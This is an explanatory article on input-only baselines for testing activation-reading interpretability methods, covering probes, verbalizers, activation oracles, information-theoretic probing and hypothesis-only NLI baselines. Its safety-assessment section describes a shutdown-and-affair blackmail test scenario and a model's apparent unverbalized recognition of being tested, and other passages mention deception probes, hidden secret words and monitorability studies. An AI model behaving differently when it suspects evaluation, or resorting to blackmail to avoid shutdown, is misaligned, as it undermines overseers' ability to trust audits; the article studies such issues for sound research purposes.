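# Input-only baselines for interpretability benchmarks: testing whether a task can be solved from the prompt alone

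## Activation-reading methods and how they are tested

A language model computes a long series of intermediate numbers to turn a prompt into a reply. Interpretability is the study of these numbers, partly in the hope of learning things about a model that its replies don't reveal, such as a secret it was trained to keep. Over the past decade, researchers have built tools that take the numbers as input and return a label, a list of concepts or a few sentences of English. To test a tool, they give it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right.

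The count of correct answers can mislead, because if the answer is in the prompt or follows from it by common knowledge, a person who never looked inside the model could score just as well. An input-only baseline checks for this with a predictor, usually another language model, that receives the prompt and the question but nothing from inside the model under study. Researchers in natural language processing found much the same problem in their own benchmarks in the late 2010s, and several of the remedies come from that field.

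### From prompt to activation

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Within a layer, an attention module carries information from one token position to another, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write this as a running sum. In slightly simplified notation, the vector after layer ℓ is

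h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

where h(0) is the token's initial vector and Attn(k) and MLP(k) are the outputs of layer k. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so an activation at a given token depends only on the text up to that token and the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Anyone who has the prompt already has the text but lacks what the weights contribute, such as a fact the model recalled or an association it acquired in later training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged when inspecting the internal state gives access to it and prompting the model does not. The target model is the model whose internal state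 is being studied.

The running example is the prompt "The delegation flew home to the United States." A researcher runs the target model on it, saves the activation at the token "States", and uses an activation-reading method to identify the country's currency from that activation. The expected answer is "dollar".

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe takes one activation and returns a label. It computes g(W·h + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned numbers, and g turns the raw scores into probabilities. For the currency question, researchers would run the target model on a few thousand sentences that name countries, save the activation at each country's name, label each activation with the right currency, and fit W and b to those pairs without changing the target model. Each new property needs new labels and a new probe. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy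 shows only that the label is decodable from the activation. The target model may not use the label, and the probe may respond to something correlated with it. For example, a currency probe could be very accurate by detecting which country the sentence names.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes one activation and returns a short list of active "features", each with a strength. An encoder maps the activation h to a much longer vector z in which nearly all entries are zero, and a decoder D rebuilds the activation from z. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

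‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over activations from a large body of text. The squared distance penalizes poor rebuilding, the other term penalizes large or numerous entries in z, and λ sets the balance. Features come out of training without names. To label one, a person or a language model looks through the texts on which it is most active and writes down what they have in common. At "States" the list would probably contain a feature for the country. Whether it would also contain one for dollars is hard to guess in advance.

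### Methods that answer in language

A verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into ordinary text. The simplest kind requires no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) copies an activation from the target model into a second forward pass, often of the same model, on a different prompt, where it replaces the vector at a placeholder token. With the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and the activation pasted over the question mark, the model tends to print the token that the activation stands for. With "The capital of X is" and the activation pasted over X, it may print a capital city. SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024) similarly patches a single activation into a prompt that asks for an interpretation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information that the activation did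 not hold. For example, if "The currency of X is" yields "dollar", the later layers may have derived that from "United States".

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a verbalizer to answer open-ended questions about activations. The name refers to this task, though other researchers also use it for the training dataset; the training method is called latent interpretation tuning. Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. An off-the-shelf language model writes a control prompt, which might tell the target model to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and the researchers save the target model's activations on that prompt. The off-the-shelf model also writes a question about how the assistant crafts its responses and an answer along the lines of "with self-assured victory", which is close to a paraphrase of the control prompt.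 The researchers then fine-tune an existing model, the verbalizer, to produce the answer from the activations and the question. After training, the verbalizer receives a question and the activations at all token positions of one layer, and returns a sentence or two.

An activation oracle is a verbalizer with broader training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that states the layer number, then a row of placeholder tokens, then any question at all. After the oracle's second layer they add one activation v to the vector h at each placeholder, scaled to the size of what is already there:

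h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues train their oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are the LatentQA questions about system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Others recast seven existing classification datasets as yes-or-no questions ("Is this sentiment positive?"). The rest are context prediction tasks, in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens of the text just before or just after a run of 1 to 20 consecutive activations. They wanted a tool for auditing, so they apply the trained oracle to fine-tuned versions of the target model, including one trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it.

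Because an oracle is flexible, it may make inferences that the target model did not. In a post on the same work, Anthropic gave the example of a target model that represents several traits of a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might make that inference itself, and the auditor would then wrongly attribute it to the target model. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder has less capacity to make such inferences.

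A natural-language autoencoder receives one activation and no question, and returns a free description of a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together, both starting as copies of the target model. The verbalizer V writes a text z from the activation h. The reconstructor R, which keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation, has to rebuild h from z alone. Training minimizes the average reconstruction loss

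‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(h)

The reconstructor is trained by regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. Unmodified copies of the target model produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to the chosen token. This fine-tuning and a penalty term during training keep the descriptions readable. The loss does not require them to be true, or to describe the model's computation rather than its prompt. Because an activation depends heavily on the text before it, a good description of that text should help the reconstructor considerably.

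### A benchmark item and three routes to its answer

An item in a typical benchmark for these methods has four parts: a prompt for the target model, a question, a reference answer and a scoring rule. The feature-extraction task, which both the Patchscopes and the LatentQA papers use, draws on triples such as (United States, currency, dollar). Other categories pair an athlete with a sport, or a product with the company that makes it. The method generates up to 20 tokens, and its output counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, regardless of case. The rule is looser for Patchscopes, where researchers paste the activation into each layer of the verbalizer in turn and count the item as correct if any of the outputs is correct.

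Suppose a verbalizer outputs "dollar". The target model may have retrieved the currency while it processed the sentence, in which case the verbalizer has reported a fact the activation carries. But the activation may carry only "United States". The verbalizer is also a language model, and it can supply the currency from its own training. A person who reads only the sentence about the delegation flying home will also say "dollar". The item scores all three answers as correct, so it cannot distinguish between them. When Li and colleagues gave a language model only the prompt and the question, it did at least as well on average as the verbalizers.

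A test item could distinguish reading the activation from inferring the answer from the prompt if the target model were fine-tuned on documents in which the United States pays in florins. Someone who saw only the prompt would still answer "dollar", so a verbalizer that output "florin" would have extracted information from the activation that is not in the prompt.

### Shortcuts, artifacts and text inversion

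A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer without the ability that the benchmark is meant to test. For example, a country's name in the prompt is a shortcut to its currency. Some shortcuts, like this one, come from the subject matter and would appear however carefully the items were assembled. A dataset artifact is a regularity that comes from how a dataset was built and can serve as a shortcut. In a benchmark for detecting deception, for instance, the honest conversations might come from an ordinary chat log and the deceptive ones from a model instructed to lie, so that every deceptive item has the word "lie" in its system prompt. A keyword search would then sort the items perfectly, and a probe trained on the activations might have learned only to detect the same word.

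The usual score for such sorting tasks is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a probe gives two deceptive conversations the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.1, the deceptive conversation scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and the keyword search in the imagined benchmark would reach 1.0. AUROC depends only on the ranking, which makes it useful for methods with a bias towards one answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, noticed that some oracles answer "No" to nearly every yes-or-no question. Their accuracy is then near chance, even when the margin between the scores for "Yes" and "No" separates the cases well.

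A verbalizer never receives the prompt, but it can still take a shortcut through it by text inversion, which means recovering the nearby text from the activations and then reasoning from that text. In the running example, the verbalizer would recover the words "the United States" from the activation and infer "dollar" from them. Bauer and colleagues describe text inversion as a confound, because a model that does this can match the score of a hypothetical true oracle while reasoning from the text as any outside reader would.

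Training seems to encourage text inversion. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, most of an oracle's training consists of predicting tokens near the activation, which is practice at this skill. Bauer and colleagues similarly object that many LatentQA questions are about prompt details that are hard to retrieve from the activations, so they reward little beyond inversion or else reward guessing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes text inversion as the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language.

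Inversion can recover at most the prompt itself, so the input-only baseline is informative even about methods that never see the prompt. If the baseline's reader is about as capable as the verbalizer, the baseline score is a reasonable estimate of what the verbalizer could score with perfect inversion.

### Activation readings in safety assessments

Developers now cite activation readings when they assess models for release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to look for signs that a model had identified a test without mentioning it in its output. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 receives information that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It does not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contains no mention of a test, but the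 autoencoder's description of its activations includes the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Many people who read that scenario would think the same. The sentence might describe the model's state, or it might be what a capable reader would infer from the plot, and we can't tell which from its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support their audit findings with other kinds of evidence. They acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all five of their quantitative evaluations, so they use the scores only to compare one autoencoder with another.

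## What beating or failing to beat a text baseline shows

In the strict information-theoretic sense, a baseline that reads only the prompt is never at a disadvantage to a method that reads activations. Activations can still offer the same information in a more convenient form, or information about something other than the prompt. The meaning of a win or a tie depends on which of these the benchmark calls for.

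### The activation holds no more than the text

Let x be the full text up to some token, including any part of the reply that the target model has already written. Let h be the activation at that token and Y the label that the benchmark asks for. For a fixed target model h = f(x), since the same text always gives the same activation. By the data-processing inequality, a function of some data cannot hold more information about a label than the data themselves:

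I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

Here, I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because a reader with the text and unlimited computing power could compute the activation by applying f.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this argument to criticize the probing studies of the time. They added the assumption that no two sentences give exactly the same embedding, which makes the mapping from text to activations reversible and the two sides of the inequality equal. Under that assumption, the language model BERT holds exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, so they doubted that probing for it was well grounded. The assumption looks sound for later models too. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025)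 gives an algorithm that recovers the exact input from internal states in linear time.

The argument also covers labels that researchers compute from the activations themselves. If Y = g(h), then Y = g(f(x)), so the text still determines the label. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines one such label. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had measured, from a model's layers, how strongly it favored a stored fact (Paris is the capital of France) over a conflicting claim in its prompt (Rome). They sorted the values into three clusters and asked the model to predict the cluster from examples, which Llama-3-70B did with 46% accuracy. Singh and colleagues reached 50% with a linear classifier trained only on the vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", taken before the first layer. Predicting the label this accurately therefore did not require access to the layers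 it was computed from.

### How activations can help all the same

An activation may be much easier to use than the text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages. The encrypted and decrypted versions hold the same information about the opponent's plans, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted ones. A transformer's layers do something similar if they turn a country's name into an activation from which a linear probe can read the currency. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to answer Pimentel and colleagues, and concludes that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

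An activation can also depend on the model's weights, which are absent from the text. The equation h = f(x) holds for one set of weights. If a benchmark includes several fine-tuned versions of a model, then h = f(x, θ), where θ stands for the weights, and a label that depends on θ can be present in h but missing from x. In one condition, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) forces target models with different secret words to give the same neutral reply, so any trace of the secret that an oracle finds there must come from the internal state.

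Finally, a researcher may alter the state directly. Steering adds a vector v to the activations during the forward pass, so that h = f(x) + v, and a reader of the prompt cannot learn v. Singh and colleagues accept that a test of whether models notice steering is designed to require more than the input, but they found success on it hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reported injected concepts at rates above chance, but they also reported an injection when the researchers had left the activations unchanged and only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. The models may have been detecting anything unusual, whether in the prompt or in the activations. A benchmark can therefore rule out a text shortcut without showing what the method responds to.

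Altering the state is also a good way to test whether a report depends on it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons at a given word. On ordinary text, the reports correlated closely with the true values. They then replaced the neuron's value with a random one during the forward pass. For neurons in early layers, at words near the end of the text, the reports still followed the new value, with correlations as high as 0.86. For late layers and earlier words, the correlations fell to chance. Those models had learned to predict the neuron's value from other signals in the context, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. This failure resembles a text shortcut, even though the models had full access to their own states. Training on randomly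 replaced values removed most of the causal bypass.

### Measuring what a reader can use

Mutual information cannot register the difference between a cipher and its plain text, so Xu and colleagues define a version that depends on the reader. They start from a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that the reader may use. V might contain all linear classifiers, or everything one language model can become within a fixed fine-tuning budget. The remaining uncertainty about Y, given an input X, is the lowest average loss that any rule in the family achieves:

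H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

where f[X](Y) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. With H_V(Y) for the loss of a reader who gets no input, V-information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so a function of x can have more V-information about the label than x does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the function makes the information already in x more usable without adding any.

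A benchmark for activation-reading methods needs the conditional form, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced. Applied to text and activations it is

I_V(h → Y | x) = H_V(Y | x) − H_V(Y | x, h)

To estimate how much information an activation adds beyond the text, a researcher trains one predictor on the text alone and another on both, then subtracts the second loss from the first. The same comparison, with scores instead of bits, measures the uplift from giving a text reader an interpretability tool.

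Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts that each name a country, and the task is to predict whether that country's currency is a dollar. Half the answers are yes, both overall and within each group of countries below, so a predictor with no input has an average loss of 1 bit. A small text classifier gives the right answer with certainty for 50 countries and guesses for the other 50, so its loss is 0.5 bits and its accuracy is 75%. A probe on the activations gives the right answer with certainty for 25 countries and guesses for the other 75, so its loss is 0.75 bits and its accuracy is 62.5%. A leaderboard would therefore rank the probe below the text classifier.

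Whether the activations add anything depends on which 25 countries the probe can classify. If the text classifier can't classify any of them, a predictor with both inputs has to guess only for the remaining 25 countries. Its loss is 0.25 bits, so the activations add 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 bits. If the text classifier can already classify all of them, the loss with both inputs stays at 0.5 bits and the activations add nothing. Subtracting the separate scores gives −0.25 bits in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

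Hewitt and colleagues found a mild version of this effect in ELMo, an older language model with two context-sensitive layers above its word vectors. They probed each layer for parts of speech, using the word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score left 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, which suggests that the second layer loses some grammatical information. Conditioning on the baseline instead gave 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the layers shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the apparent loss was information already available in the word vectors.

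If we replace the small text classifier with a language model that knows all 100 currencies, H_V(Y | x) drops to zero and so does the conditional information, even though the activations haven't changed. This suggests testing a win by repeating the comparison with a stronger text reader. For a fixed target model, the advantage should shrink, because the conditional information is zero with an unlimited family of predictors. But if the label depends on a secret that lies only in the weights or in an injected vector, a stronger text reader won't eliminate the advantage.

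Scores from activations also depend on the method used to read them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a linear probe detected information about a hint in a model's activations, but natural-language autoencoders, an activation oracle and a simpler decoding method all failed to turn it into text that a monitor could use. A poor score from a method that puts activations into words is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack the answer.

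A method that ties with the text baseline may still read the activations, but its score on the benchmark is not evidence that it does.

### How much the baseline may see

So far the baseline has had the full prompt, but researchers give baselines anything from the bare question to unlimited samples of the target model's behaviour. That choice determines what beating the baseline rules out.

| The baseline predictor has | A higher score for the activation-reading method rules out |
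|---|---|
| The question alone | Guessing from the wording and from common answers |
| The question and the tokens near the activation | Reading the nearby words |
| The question and the full prompt | Anything this predictor can infer from the prompt |
| The prompt and the target model's reply | Anything it can infer from that one exchange |
| Many samples of the target model's behaviour | Anything it can learn by testing the target model from outside |
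| The target model itself, with the prompt and the question | Anything the target model will say when asked in this way |

The second row is a common source of unearned wins, because an activation can reflect any of the text before it. Suppose a system prompt mentions that the user is a nurse, and an auditor takes an activation 500 tokens later, at the end of the user's question. A baseline that sees only the last 20 tokens cannot identify the profession. A verbalizer that names it beats the baseline, but may only have recovered a word from the system prompt. A fair baseline gets all the text before the activation and none of the text after it, which the activation cannot reflect.

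Even a baseline with very little context can be hard to beat if the task is easy enough. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT's embeddings give about a word's part of speech, and how much the word alone gives without its sentence. The estimate was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. They attributed this to the task, since few words are ambiguous in their part of speech.

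The last row is a special case when the verbalizer and the target model share weights, because the text reader then has the target model's knowledge and, as it processes the prompt, computes much the same activations that the verbalizer would receive. In terms of V-information, the reader's family comes close to containing f. Millicent Li and colleagues used one model as target, verbalizer and text reader in their experiments on currencies and similar facts. They point out that such an evaluation can show whether processing has removed information about the input, but not whether the target model has added knowledge of its own.

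If the target model can answer from the prompt alone and an unrelated model of similar ability cannot, the answer probably comes from the target's weights, but an auditor could have got it by asking the target. When the target is a fine-tuned model, these two text baselines are naturally different models. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an activation oracle to test whether a fine-tuned target believed it was being evaluated. The oracle is a copy of the base model with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The base model is the text baseline that matches the oracle, and the fine-tuned model is the one with the target's knowledge. A benchmark of this kind would ideally report results for both.

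### What counts as privileged

Much of the disagreement over whether activations convey "privileged" information comes from the choice of baseline. Millicent Li and colleagues use black-box access, such as prompting, as their baseline. This suits auditing, where prompting is the easier alternative, but it makes the result depend on how well someone prompts, because a model's answer to one question may include information that its answer to another leaves out.

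*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a more demanding comparison for a model's reports on itself. Under its definition, a model introspects only if its process is more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper rejects the looser definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires an accurate self-report with a causal link to the state it describes. The counterexample to that definition is a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and correctly concludes that they have a fever. The report is accurate and causally linked to the fever, but anyone in the room could have made it by reading the thermometer.

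Song and colleagues tested whether models can judge their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. In a second study, they were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

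This definition needs its limit on resources. By the data-processing inequality, a third party with the weights and unlimited compute could recompute any activation from the text, so no activation would be privileged. However, the definition is hard to apply to open-weight models. Running the target model with a linear probe attached takes little more compute than the forward pass alone, so the verdict may depend on whether training the probe counts toward the limit.

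Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *In-Context Neurofeedback* by using an observer who has only the input and output texts. They told models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximize a score, without revealing that the score came from a probe on the models' own activations. Because the sentence never changed, a model could not succeed by writing more cheerful text. Effects were small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets.

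The same information can be privileged for one observer and not for another. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices according to random preferences that the training data never stated. The model's reports of these preferences correlated at 0.54 with the preferences behind its choices. Neither untuned models nor an observer of a single conversation could guess the preferences. But an observer who collects enough choices can estimate them by regression, which is how the researchers measured them.

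### Are models explained best by themselves?

Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compare with yet another outsider: a different model that has had the same training as an explainer. Their hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The target stays fixed, and the "self" explainer is a fine-tuned copy of it. They tried three tasks:

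- In feature description, the explainer receives a sparse-autoencoder feature as a vector and describes the inputs that activate it. A language model scores the description against a reference.
- In activation patching, the researchers run the target on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", overwrite activations at one token with those from the same prompt about Rome, and ask the explainer whether and how the answer changes.
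- In input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts the answer without the hint.

The table gives judge scores for the first task and the percentage of exactly correct explanations for the others.

| Task and target model | Explainer's input | Copy of the target | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description, Llama-3.1-8B | Feature vector | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
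| Activation patching, Qwen3-8B | Text and activation | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| The same, activation removed | Text | 59.9 | not reported |
| Activation patching, Llama-3.1-8B | Text and activation | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3-8B) |
| The same, activation removed | Text | 45.2 | not reported |
| Input ablation, Qwen3-8B | Text | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Input ablation, Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen3-8B) |

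The copy wins every comparison in the table, including in both directions where the researchers swapped the models, so the result isn't just due to one model being the better explainer. Singh and colleagues object that this follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own representational space, whereas another model first has to learn a translation.

In feature description, the advantage seems to belong to any model whose activations are similar to the target's, whether or not it is the target. Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, both closely related to the target, scored 77.0 and 77.1, as good as the copy of the target. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored 63.9 when its translation layer started from random values and 74.1 when the researchers first fitted that layer to align the two models' activations. Belinda Li and colleagues themselves report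 that explainers do better the more their activations resemble the target's.

The objection does not apply to input ablation, where the explainer receives only text and there is no vector to translate. The copy still leads by 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. A more likely reason is that a copy of the target can work out what the target would answer without the hint. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation in discussing earlier work by Binder and colleagues. In that work, as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) summarizes it, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation is privileged access but deny that it is introspection in the psychological sense. This distinction matters little to an auditor who only wants correct predictions.

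*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A model's explanations of its own answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. Barez and colleagues reviewed this literature and concluded that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

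The rows with the activation removed are the most informative for a benchmark designer. Without any activation, Qwen's copy scored 59.9 on patching, higher than the 54.1 Llama scored with one. Reading the activation added only about four points to the copy's score for Qwen and three for Llama, so most of the copy's performance came from the text and the shared weights. Someone who compared only the copy with the other model would have attributed the whole ten-point gap to access to internal states.

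*Introspective Coupling* (2026) finds that when training an explainer to explain a fixed target changes the explainer's own behaviour, its explanations match its new behaviour better than the target's. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target may likewise describe fluently and accurately what it would do itself, so an auditor has to check separately that the target would do the same.

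## Hypothesis-only and other partial-input baselines in language datasets

A partial-input baseline is a model that must answer benchmark items with part of each item missing. Researchers developed it for natural language inference, a task about pairs of sentences, by hiding one sentence of each pair. Later experiments clarified what its successes and failures mean and showed that both are easy to misinterpret.

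### How the labels leaked

A model for natural language inference reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, or neutral if it could be either. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," the entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral one is that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she isn't taking money for any of them.

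The workers wrote hundreds of thousands of such sentences and seem to have settled into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. For entailment, workers made the caption vaguer, so that a dog became an animal and an exact number became "at least" or "some". For neutral, they added a purpose or a detail, which made those sentences longer. For contradiction, they often used a negation or said that the person in the photo was asleep. The instructions may have contributed, since their example used "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and "to catch a stick" for neutral.

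Someone who checked the items one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each label is correct. The pattern appears only across thousands of items. To detect it, researchers train a classifier that never sees a premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the general recipe:

1. Choose which part of each item the model may see.
2. Remove the rest from every item, for training and testing alike.
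3. Fit a fresh model to the reduced training items.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test items.

Through training, the model can learn patterns specific to one dataset. A language model that is only prompted with the reduced items can apply general knowledge but may miss these patterns.

### What the hypothesis-only models scored

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label (the majority-class baseline). On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from several genres, it scored 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the majority-class baseline.

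At about the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), retraining the neural network InferSent on hypotheses alone. The table gives test accuracy in percent, except for MultiNLI, where it gives development-set accuracy.

| Dataset | Source of the pairs | Majority class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
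| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| SciTail | Workers labelled existing pairs | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | Workers labelled existing pairs | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Add-one RTE | Workers labelled existing pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Workers labelled existing pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
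| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPE | Workers labelled existing pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The hypothesis-only model clearly beat the majority class on six datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published result from models given both sentences, 80.6%. On the other four datasets it gave every item the most common label.

The causes differed between datasets. Many SPR hypotheses are claims that something was sentient, which a model can predict to be true of experts and false of a campaign. Poliak and colleagues considered this a different kind of bias, since knowledge of the world is arguably part of understanding language. In FN+, the cue was bad grammar. In a sample of hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

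The four ties are less reassuring than they look. In DPR, the hypothesis repeats the premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient." A person can judge that sentence without the premise, and Poliak and colleagues noted that this design should favour a hypothesis-only model. Their model still scored at chance, probably because it lacked the necessary common knowledge. A current language model would presumably do much better from the hypothesis alone, so a weak model's chance score is little evidence that a stronger model would also fail.

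Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to split the test sets into easy items, which it got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated the field's progress. Some of the gap may exist because the items the classifier got wrong are also harder for other reasons.

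Better models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report in *HypoNLI* that RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 82.7% on the same hard items. They also built a stricter test using phrases that strongly predict a label. RoBERTa scored 98.9% when all such phrases in a hypothesis pointed to the right label and 75.8% when they all pointed to a wrong one.

### Questions without passages, pictures or even questions

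Reading comprehension has two natural partial inputs, the passage and the question. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) left existing models unchanged and scrambled one of the two. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the word was a verb, a model trained with scrambled stories scored 55.7%, while the same model trained with the real stories scored 52.5%. By contrast, accuracy on a set of CNN news articles with anonymized names fell from 77.8% to 25.6% without the passage. On SQuAD, where the answer is a span of the passage, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 79.1 to 4.0. Later, *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) found that automated systems could do significantly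 better than chance with no access to the passage.

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that always answering "yes" scored 87% on a popular dataset's questions beginning "Do you see a". People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they tended to ask about things the pictures contained. A model given only the question scored 48.2% overall, and the best model given both the question and the picture scored 60.4%.

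Goyal and colleagues addressed this by balancing the answers to each question. They showed workers 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. A model that cannot see the pictures has to give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong. Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would not have solved the problem, because the wording of a question would still have predicted its answer.

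The repair was incomplete, because workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the new picture had the same answer as the old one. After training on a balanced set as large as the original, the question-only model scored 41.5% and the best model given the picture as well scored 56.1%, so the advantage of having the picture grew from 12.2 points to 14.6. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) describes a more recent test that uses image generators to produce unusual pictures for which the correct answer is highly improbable from the question alone.

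In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions, along with some worked examples in the same format. Accuracy was significantly above the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test with four options per item.

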